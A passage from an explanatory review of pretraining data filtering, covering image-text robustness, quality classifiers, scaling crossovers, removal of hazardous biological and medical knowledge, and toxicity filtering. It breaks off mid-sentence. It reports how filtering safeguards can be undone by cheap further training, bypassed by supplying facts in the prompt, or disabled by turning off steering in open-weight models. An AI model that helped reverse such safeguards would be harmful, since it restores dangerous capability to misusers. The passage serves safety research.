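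When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on a mix of YFCC and LAION, a public dataset filtered from Common Crawl, its effective robustness was between those of models trained on each source alone. This happened both with 7.5 million image-text pairs from each source and with all 30 million available pairs, so using only part of each source doesn't explain the result.

They account for this with a simplified classifier. Each dataset has a direction in which its two classes differ, and a model trained on it learns roughly that direction. The closer this is to a test set's own direction, the better the model does on that test. If both tests are equally noisy, the model's robustness is

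slope = cos(angle to the new test) / cos(angle to the ordinary test)

A slope of 1 means the model does equally well on photographs and sketches. Suppose the direction for photographs is 0° and the direction for sketches is 60°. Training on a source at 10° gives a slope of about 0.65, and training on a source at 25° gives 0.90. Training on an equal mixture of the two gives a direction of about 17.5° and a slope of 0.77, which is better than the first source alone but worse than the second.

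Mixing sources can still be reasonable. Different sources did best on different tests, so a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect may reasonably accept an intermediate result on all of them. Effective robustness also subtracts gains that come from higher general accuracy, so a larger mixed dataset could improve accuracy on every test and still count as diluted. In the maze experiments described earlier, more variety clearly helped, perhaps because every maze followed the same rules. Web sources, by contrast, can differ in what a model learns from them about how pictures relate to words.

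The same simplified model shows how filtering could help. Suppose a developer filters the raw data with an existing classifier that is more robust than one trained on that data, keeping examples more often when they agree with the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training on the filtered data then gives a better average slope than training on the raw data. But the new slope can't exceed the existing classifier's, so the added robustness comes from whatever other dataset made that classifier robust. LAION used CLIP as a filter in roughly this way, though Nguyen and colleagues hadn't established that CLIP was more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

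Nguyen (2026), who led the earlier study, concludes in *Data as Foundation* that increasingly aggressive filters tend to overfit to existing benchmarks and exclude useful material, such as non-English content. The dissertation proposes recaptioning badly captioned images and rewriting discarded documents. The rewriting roughly doubled the supply of useful text.

### How the best filter changes with more training

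A filtered dataset is smaller, so a model trained for a fixed number of steps sees each example more often. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) tested how this repetition affects CLIP models. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and applied a filter like LAION's, which keeps a pair only if an existing CLIP model scores the image and caption as a good match. About 10% of the pairs passed.

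When each model trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. The advantage shrank with longer training, and beyond about 450 million examples the unfiltered data gave better results. By then, training had used each pair in the filtered data about 35 times and each pair in the unfiltered data only three or four times.

Goyal and colleagues describe the process with an equation for a model's error after n examples:

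error = a × n^b + d

Here d is the error that no amount of training can remove, a is a constant, and b is a negative number that measures how useful the data is. The further b is below zero, the faster the error falls. For the best-matched tenth of the pairs, b was −0.18, and for the fourth-best tenth it was −0.10. They assume that b halves after every τ repeats. If τ were 4, b for the best tenth would weaken from −0.18 on the first pass to −0.09 on the fifth, and fresh pairs from the fourth-best tenth would then be more useful. In their experiments, the best tenth also became less useful than the fourth-best after about four passes.

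They used the equation to estimate the best filter for different lengths of training, with a scoring method that hides any writing in the image before checking the match:

| Examples seen in training | Best share to keep |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 million | Top 10% |
| 100 to 350 million | Top 20% |
| More than 350 million | Top 30% |

The exact thresholds may not apply to larger pools. CLIP learns by comparing pairs with one another, so ten times as many pairs allow about 100 times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues note that filtered data from a larger pool might therefore stay useful through many more repeats.

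### How a classifier selects text

Text filters usually rely on the method outlined at the start, in which a classifier compares ordinary documents with a small set of chosen ones. Let p_good(x) be the probability of finding a document like x in the chosen set, and p_web(x) the probability of finding one in the crawl. If the classifier is as accurate as possible and trains on equal numbers of both, its score is

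score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

The ranking therefore depends on the ratio p_good(x)/p_web(x). Suppose news articles make up 10% of the chosen set and 20% of the crawl, while step-by-step explanations make up 1% of the chosen set and 0.1% of the crawl. The ratio is 0.5 for news and 10 for explanations, so a strict filter will keep the explanations and delete the news, even though news is ten times as common in the chosen set.

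A classifier has to score billions of documents, so *MiniCPM4* (2025), which presents a family of language models for phones and other small devices, uses a simple word-based classifier. A language model would have needed much more computing power. Classifiers can also reject good writing in dialect or colloquial language, according to research cited in *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025).

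### The 2024 case for filtering text

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest public comparison of text filters at the time. They extracted 240 trillion tokens from all Common Crawl archives before 2023 and ran 416 experiments with different training sets. At each scale, they kept the model design, training code and number of training tokens the same, so differences in results came from the data.

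Their best dataset, DCLM-Baseline, was made in four steps: better text extraction from web pages, hand-written rules to remove spam and other junk, deduplication, and filtering with a quality classifier. The classifier mattered most. Models with 7 billion parameters scored from 35% to 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, depending on the classifier's details. The most successful classifier was a simple one that used single words and pairs of adjacent words. Its examples of good text came from answers to instructions and from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. Human ratings of document quality helped little in finding good training data.

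A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 64% on MMLU. It beat the previous best model with openly available training data by 6.6 percentage points and used 40% less computing power. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much computing power.

Li and colleagues also found that datasets ranked in much the same order at small and large scales. The correlation between scores at the smallest scale and at the 7-billion-parameter scale was 0.84, and it was higher for the scales in between. But at every scale, the number of training tokens was about 1.8% of the number in the pool. A filter that kept 2% of the pool could therefore supply a whole training run without repeating any text, while a model trained on unfiltered text would never see 98% of the pool. The experiments identify the best small part of the web to train on once, but they can't show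 what happens when there is enough computing power to train on everything several times.

### Higher scores without better prediction

Some of the benefit of filtering may come from a match between the selected text and the tests. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first released in 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, compared the two by training models with 350 million parameters on classifier-selected web text. The researchers varied the chosen set and the share of the crawl that the filter kept, always leaving enough text to avoid repetition.

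Stricter filtering usually raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of basic science questions. If this happened because the selected text resembled the chosen set, the models should also have become better at predicting that set. For most chosen sets, prediction improved at first and then got worse as the filter became stricter. For two of them, the strictest filters gave worse predictions than no filter.

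The ratio in the classifier's score explains this. When the researchers divided a chosen set into tenths by score, stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top tenth and sharply worsened prediction of the bottom tenth. The filter had in effect narrowed the chosen set to the documents least like ordinary web text, which were also the ones most like the science questions.

This narrowing can raise test scores. The researchers built a large "good" dataset from the top 20% of the crawl, and a model trained directly on it scored 50.1% on ARC-Easy. They then used that dataset as the chosen set for a second classifier, and another model trained on the top 1% of the crawl scored 53.8%.

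They also tested whether training on cleaner data makes a model better at predicting dirtier text. When "dirty" meant documents with their tokens in random order, models trained on cleaner mixtures generally did better on the dirtier mixtures too, but there was no such pattern when "clean" meant a high classifier score. The classifier score seems to reflect a preferred style or subject more than general usefulness. The higher scores of models trained on filtered data are real, but they are mainly evidence of better performance on material that resembles the selected text.

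### When no filter wins

Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset gives the best model when computing power is unlimited. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Approximate tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
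| Repetition | Pages without many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters above and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages without duplicates and with high quality scores | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of different sizes on each version for different numbers of steps, often repeating the data many times. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that comes next, and averaged it over three collections: cleaned English web pages, educational web pages and text written by language models.

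With little computing power, training on the unfiltered text gave the worst results. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered text, and a still larger model might have improved on it.

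DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because 14 million tokens is very little text for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, slightly more than RefinedWeb had. Large models still did better with the unfiltered text, given enough training.

The result agrees with Goyal and colleagues' work on images, which found that a filter's advantage gradually disappears as the filtered data is repeated. It adds that model size matters, because a small language model may never benefit from unfiltered text however long it trains. It also goes further than Goyal and colleagues, who generally recommend loosening filters rather than removing them.

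### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues then made the unfiltered sample worse in two ways. In one, they invented 10,000 words from random letters and filled documents with random sequences of these words. In the other, they took extra pages from Common Crawl and shuffled the words within each page.

Both kinds of junk hurt the smallest model, and the damage shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, adding shuffled pages eventually improved the model, even when there were several times as many shuffled pages as normal ones. But with the largest addition, eight times the size of the original sample, the model had not caught up after 100 billion tokens of training, although its loss was still falling.

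A shuffled page still contains information. If "France", "Paris" and "capital" appear together, a model can learn that they are related without seeing them in a sentence. The gain therefore came partly from new material, so it doesn't show that noise itself is useful. Random strings contain no such information, and they mostly neither helped nor harmed large models. A small amount (20%) slightly improved performance, which Mohri and colleagues attribute either to reduced overfitting or to an accidental similarity to real text.

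Shuffled pages caused one lasting problem, because a model can easily tolerate bad data only when something in the context identifies it. The first word of a shuffled page is a random word from that page, and at that point the model can't tell whether the page is shuffled. A model trained with twice as many shuffled pages as normal ones lost its advantage on the opening words of normal pages. Mohri and colleagues don't expect larger models to avoid this.

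### Why large models may tolerate bad data

The linear predictor described earlier, which learns several tasks whose inputs don't overlap, suggests why size matters. Its capacity is its rank, r, the number of components it can use. Each independent pattern in the data has a strength, σ, that depends partly on how often it occurs. With unlimited data, the best possible predictor keeps the r strongest patterns and drops the rest. Its extra error is the sum of the squared strengths it drops:

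extra error = σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + …

Suppose two useful tasks each need one component and have squared strengths of 9 and 4. A rank-2 predictor learns both, so it has no extra error. Now add a junk task with a squared strength of 6. The rank-2 predictor now does best by learning the junk task and the stronger useful task, and its error rises by 4 because it drops the weaker useful task. A rank-3 predictor learns all three and has no extra error.

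A filter would help the smaller predictor and make no difference to the larger one. This matches the experiments, but the explanation came after the results, and a transformer is much more complicated than a linear predictor. The assumption that inputs always reveal the task also fails in some real cases, including the first word of a shuffled page. The explanation covers only unusual inputs, not wrong outcomes.

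### The projected crossover

Even if unfiltered text eventually gives better results, the training required may be impractical. A model with 1 billion parameters began to do better with unfiltered text than with RefinedWeb after about one pass through a 670-million-token sample, three passes through a 2-billion-token sample, and ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. A sample 15 times larger therefore needed about 150 times as much training. A model with 80 million parameters did not do better with unfiltered text on the largest sample. Larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, needed fewer passes.

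Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the data. Both methods put the crossover near 10³⁰ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations), about 2,000 times the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used in the largest training run they cite. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

The agreement between the two methods offers limited reassurance because they imply very different training runs. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so at 10³⁰ FLOP, a model trained on four passes through the crawl would have around 170 trillion parameters. A model trained on 600 tokens per parameter would have around 17 trillion parameters and go through the crawl about 40 times. Both runs are far beyond the experiments, whose largest sample was about 24,000 times smaller than the full crawl.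 The projection also covers only RefinedWeb, so it gives no crossover point for the stricter DCLM-Baseline.

### How far the no-filter result reaches

Loss on three collections of English text is a narrow measure of generalisation. Two of the collections consist of selected web pages, which makes it more impressive that training on unfiltered text gave lower loss. But *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that filtering can raise test scores without lowering loss, so a comparison based on loss may miss some benefits of filtering. Mohri and colleagues also used three small question-answering tests and found roughly the same trends, though the results were much noisier. They didn't test planning or robustness to deliberately shifted data. Nor did they measure toxicity, dangerous knowledge or bad conduct, and a model that predicts unfiltered web text better could well be better at producing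 the harmful parts of it.

The result also depends on web content being mostly correct. For the brief check of Common Crawl mentioned earlier, Mohri and colleagues took questions from four MMLU subjects, searched for pages with matching keywords, and asked a language model whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer.

| Subject | Average number of supporting pages | Average number of refuting pages |
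|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by at least 12 to 1, though most pages did neither. All four subjects have textbook answers and rare keywords that make the search easy. Health rumours or political claims could have a much worse ratio.

The experiments stop at pretraining, and post-training could shrink or enlarge the differences. They use ordinary transformers, and designs that send each token through only part of the network may be less stable on messy data. The crawl ends before 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text. Small random samples also contain fewer duplicates than the full crawl.

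For now, most developers have more text than they can afford to train on, and all of these studies support filtering in that situation. The case for filtering weakens when the filtered text runs out. Mohri and colleagues cite research on language models that found diminishing returns after about four passes through the same data. A developer about to begin a fifth pass through heavily filtered text might therefore do better to loosen the filter, if the model is large enough to cope with the lower-quality text this adds.

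## Can filtering keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?

A filter against dangerous knowledge has to select by subject, because selecting for general quality can increase what a model learns about hazardous topics. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) contains a harmless example. While preparing an experiment on medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford found that even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on general web text, so they switched to a collection of educational pages to get enough biomedical material.

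### Ignorance instead of refusal

Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous questions, and many also run separate programs that screen questions and answers. Neither measure removes the knowledge, and carefully worded prompts can sometimes draw it out. The problem is worse for open-weight models because anyone can download the parameters, run the model without the screening programs, and train it further until it stops refusing. "Unlearning" methods, which alter a trained model to suppress a subject, have also proved easy to reverse.

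Filtering the pretraining data is meant to produce a model that never learned a hazardous subject. Earlier sections treated gaps in the training data as a fault because a model's predictions are unreliable there. Here unreliable predictions are the goal, as long as the gap doesn't extend beyond that subject.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included extra instructional and specialist material. They measured hazardous knowledge by proxy, using WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

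Their filter has two stages:

1. A keyword search looks for technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the hazardous topics. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data.
2. A classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reads the remaining documents and deletes those it scores as hazardous.

The whole filtering process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. But O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier only in the weak filter, and only on the last 50 billion tokens. In the main pretraining data, they deleted every document that the keyword search flagged (8.42% of the total). In the last 50 billion tokens, the strong filter also deleted everything flagged (9.36%), while the weak filter deleted only the flagged documents that the classifier also rejected (4.96%). The models' lack of dangerous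 knowledge is therefore probably due more to the keyword search than to the classifier.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing would give 25%. The unfiltered model scored only about 50%. To measure the filtered model's ignorance more accurately, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test in which the model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives.

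The filtered models scored at about chance level on the harder test. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the remaining multiple-choice questions, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

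### How much further training the effect survived

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filter's effect withstood more than ten times as much of this training as existing post-training safeguards did. The filtered models also still lacked the knowledge after further training on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking. This matters because ordinary users often adapt a model to their own documents and could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

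*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the Deep Ignorance filter with less than $100 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power isn't much of an obstacle and expect the data to be harder to get. The WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they are fairly harmless. Nobody has established how much material of that quality an attacker would need.

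O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter with false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with incorrect biology, then mixed these into the final stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit weaknesses in the tests.

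### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so a model connected to a search engine could recover much of what the filter had removed. The researchers point out that a person with the same search engine could find the information directly, which limits how much the model adds.

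Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection. But no combination of defences held when the models were trained further on the subject and then given the abstract with each question. O'Brien has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models become more capable.

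This weakness can be useful when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer could give trusted biologists access to a database of the removed material and withhold it from everyone else.

### What each kind of filter error costs

A filter can miss hazardous documents or delete harmless ones. Two measures describe these errors:

- precision = hazardous documents deleted / all documents deleted
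- recall = hazardous documents deleted / all hazardous documents

Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents includes 1,000 hazardous ones and 10,000 harmless ones about biology. Suppose also that all the harmless documents the filters delete are about biology.

| Filter | Hazardous documents deleted | Harmless documents deleted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 950 | 3,800 | 20% | 95% |
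| Keywords, then classifier | 800 | 800 | 50% | 80% |

The keyword filter leaves 50 hazardous documents but removes 38% of the harmless biology. Adding the classifier cuts that figure to 8% but leaves 200 hazardous documents. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of deleting too much.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, equal to 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The keyword filter scores 0.33 and the two-stage filter 0.62, even though the two-stage filter leaves more hazardous text. A developer mainly worried about misuse may therefore need another measure.

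Precision also depends on how rare the hazardous documents are. The two-stage filter wrongly deletes only 0.8% of harmless documents, but half its deletions are mistakes because harmless documents are 99 times as common as hazardous ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the same filter would have a precision of 99%.

### Deleting words instead of documents

Some of these losses occur because documents mix subjects. If a 1,000-word article on vaccines contains 50 hazardous words, a document filter must either keep those 50 or delete the other 950 with them. Rathi and Radford tested filters that work on single tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related knowledge worth keeping.

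Nobody had a large collection of text with every medical token marked, so they made one in stages:

1. They took a language model that other researchers had already analysed with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, and a third picked out those related to medicine. About 600 passed a quality check.
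2. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature. This marks the whole of "insert the catheter", for example, and not just "catheter".
4. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which was cheap enough to run on the full training data. It reads the text in both directions, because only the context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

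They then filtered in two ways. In loss masking, the new model reads medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads the original.

In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering worsened predictions of medical text as much as document filtering did, but did less damage to predictions of biology text. The advantage held across a wide range of filter settings.

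### Larger models, larger effects

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the computing power to match the document-filtered model, and less than a seven-thousandth to match the one trained with token removal. Both gaps grew with model size.

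The 7,000-fold figure measures how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, not how much effort it would take to teach the subject later. When the researchers trained the largest models on medical papers, the token-removal model needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with an unlearning method to catch up with the unfiltered model, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

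Filter errors matter more than high overall accuracy might suggest. When Rathi and Radford randomly changed some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Deleting more tokens could compensate for an inaccurate classifier, especially in larger models, but it made the models worse at everything else. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend with model size might eventually reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

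### What happens to harmless knowledge

The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology. Their scores in other sciences and non-scientific subjects didn't fall. The harmless knowledge they lost was therefore mostly in areas closely related to medicine, the subject being removed.

But the token-filtered models also gave false answers about what they hadn't learned. Another language model judged their answers to common health questions roughly ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. In a real product, a filter meant to prevent one harmful pattern could therefore create another, unless the model also learned to say that it couldn't answer.

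Rathi and Radford found that token filtering can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject. After training to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones, the token-removal model refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. They suggest that a token-filtered model can tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't, which is simpler than recognising toxicity, because the words in toxic text also appear in harmless text. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing between branches of medicine, so a developer couldn't easily teach them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about another.

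### Which findings have other researchers repeated?

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison between token and document filtering with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Token filtering again made medical knowledge harder to restore than document filtering did, but the difference was smaller than in the original study. Undoing token filtering took 1.26 times as much further training as undoing document filtering in the smallest model, and 2.16 times as much in the largest. The filter for the largest model also removed a greater share of tokens, so model size may not explain the whole increase.

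In Glarou and Jaggi's main comparison, token filtering removed more medical knowledge than document filtering, but it also did more damage to the models' knowledge of biology. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, because a fair test of harm to biology knowledge has to compare filters that remove equal amounts of medical knowledge.

The largest document-filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of further training to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, compared with the roughly 300 million used in *Deep Ignorance*. The subjects, models and definitions of recovery differ, however. A model may get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas answering exam questions requires particular facts. Claims about how well filtering withstands further training therefore depend heavily on the test.

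Glarou and Jaggi's method adds occasional training steps that make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. In the largest model, recovering the removed knowledge then took about 2 million tokens of text, 20 times as much as with document filtering alone. That is still only 0.01% of the pretraining text.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, as it had in language models. But further training on the removed proteins restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute,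 which also took part in *Deep Ignorance*, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the trend in language models to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. The team included researchers from Anthropic, where Rathi also works. None of these studies repeats *Deep Ignorance* at its full size, so the evidence that filtering removes knowledge selectively is stronger than the evidence on how long a large language model would stay ignorant.

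### What developers have said about using such filters

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of filtering out material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the material and one without, and added other documents to the filtered dataset to keep both sets the same size. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless knowledge.

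Chen and colleagues describe the drop in score as a 33% reduction because they measure it relative to random guessing, which would score 25%. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above it. The reduction is real but small in absolute terms, at 2.9 points, since the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. They didn't test whether further training or information in the prompt would restore the lost knowledge.

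Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can score well on test documents and still fail to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. A large language model given written instructions was the best at classifying artificial test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. But when they used it to recheck documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. Using the smaller classifier alone worked better. They suggest that real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents.

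According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it filtered the training data for its 2025 open-weight model, particularly to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found several similar statements from large developers, but none gave precise details of what the filters removed, how much, or how well they worked. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep such details secret because of competition and copyright concerns.

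Some filters described in 2026 are narrower. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new language model, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Developers of biological models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

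Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed knowledge. If a vetted laboratory needs a model that knows advanced virology, the developer has to train another one. In the research Anthropic describes, Roland and colleagues instead direct what a model learns about each hazardous subject into a separate group of parameters. The developer can delete that group from the public version and keep it for trusted users.

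In tests, deleting a group removed the subject about as well as filtering did, and far better when only some of the hazardous text was labelled. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) had found a similar advantage for a related method that removed biology from models trained on Wikipedia. But Anthropic has not used the newer method in any Claude model. It also cautions that some hazardous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

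## Does removing toxic text make a model less toxic?

Toxic text is text that is insulting, threatening or obscene. Filtering it out of the training data is meant to change what a model tends to write, not what it knows. Because a language model imitates its training data, removing toxic text should make it less toxic. Early experiments supported this but also found drawbacks. More recent ones suggest that including some toxic text in the training data can make a model's behaviour easier to correct.

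### Early evidence for filtering

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes an early attempt to detoxify GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on the non-toxic part of a collection of about 150,000 web documents. Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested this kind of further training and three other methods in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). People who compared the outputs judged all four detoxified versions less toxic than ordinary GPT-2.

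However, GPT-2 had already learned from toxic text in pretraining. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) filtered the data before training models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch. They scored documents with the Perspective API, a public tool that rates how likely text is to be toxic, from 0 to 1, and deleted everything above a chosen score.

The most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text. They were also the worst at recognising it, even after fine-tuning for that task, which matters to anyone who wants a model to moderate a forum. Their answers to questions unrelated to toxicity got worse too:

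| Documents deleted | Data left | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic documents (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues note that the loss of data may explain the decline. The last row suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because deleting the least toxic 8% of the data improved the answers, while deleting the most toxic 5% made them slightly worse. Deleting the least toxic documents also produced the models best at recognising toxicity.

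When Longpre and colleagues deleted training documents that a classifier rated as low quality, the models produced more toxic text. This may be partly because books scored well for quality but contained more profanity and sexual material than other sources. But deleting the highest-quality documents also increased toxic output, so the quality score alone can't explain the effect.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

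These models had not been post-trained to correct their behaviour, but the models most people use have. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked which pretraining data gives the least toxic model after correction.

The training data combined C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, as the non-toxic text with posts from the anonymous forum 4chan as the toxic text. The amount of C4 stayed fixed while the proportion of 4chan rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. Each dataset had between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens, and two models with 1 billion parameters each were trained on every mixture.

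Li and colleagues then tried several corrections:

- Prompting adds an instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content.
- Steering finds a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity, then shifts the activity away from it while the model writes. They applied it to 30 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers.
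- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one better than the other.

The Perspective API scored the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, for toxicity from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also measured loss on ordinary web text to see how much each correction had damaged the model's general ability to predict language. Each table cell gives the ToxiGen score, the RealToxicityPrompts score and the loss, and lower is better for all three.

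| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 / 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 / 31.0 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 / 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 / 2.68 | 37.6 / 25.8 / 2.71 |
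| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 / 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 / 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on C4, as expected. After every correction, it was less toxic.

Comparing the models at equal steering strengths exaggerates the 4chan model's advantage, though, because steering damaged that model more. A fairer comparison is between models with similar losses, such as the C4 model with strong steering (2.88) and the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85). Here the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, the losses were also close, and the 4chan model was less toxic on both benchmarks. The DPO result is perhaps the most useful to developers, because DPO is an ordinary post-training method and there was almost no difference in loss. The benefit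 with supervised fine-tuning was small.

Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan data. It rose again at higher proportions but stayed below the level of the C4 model. With DPO, 10% gave the lowest score on RealToxicityPrompts and 15% the lowest on ToxiGen. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right proportion for their own models by experiment.

When the models were strongly steered, automatically generated prompts designed to draw out harmful answers succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the C4 model. The difference is 15 out of 200 prompts, so it could be chance.

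The main comparison can't show that toxicity itself was responsible. 4chan data also adds slang, arguments and informal conversation, some of which C4's cleaning rules may have removed. Training another model with the same amount of polite forum text instead would help separate these effects. The result also depends on keeping the steering on. Anyone can turn it off in an open-weight model, and the 4chan model is then the more toxic of the two.

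### Why a clearly represented concept is easier to suppress

Li and colleagues explain their results through the geometry of the network. A model can represent a concept as a direction in its internal activity, but it has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions therefore overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

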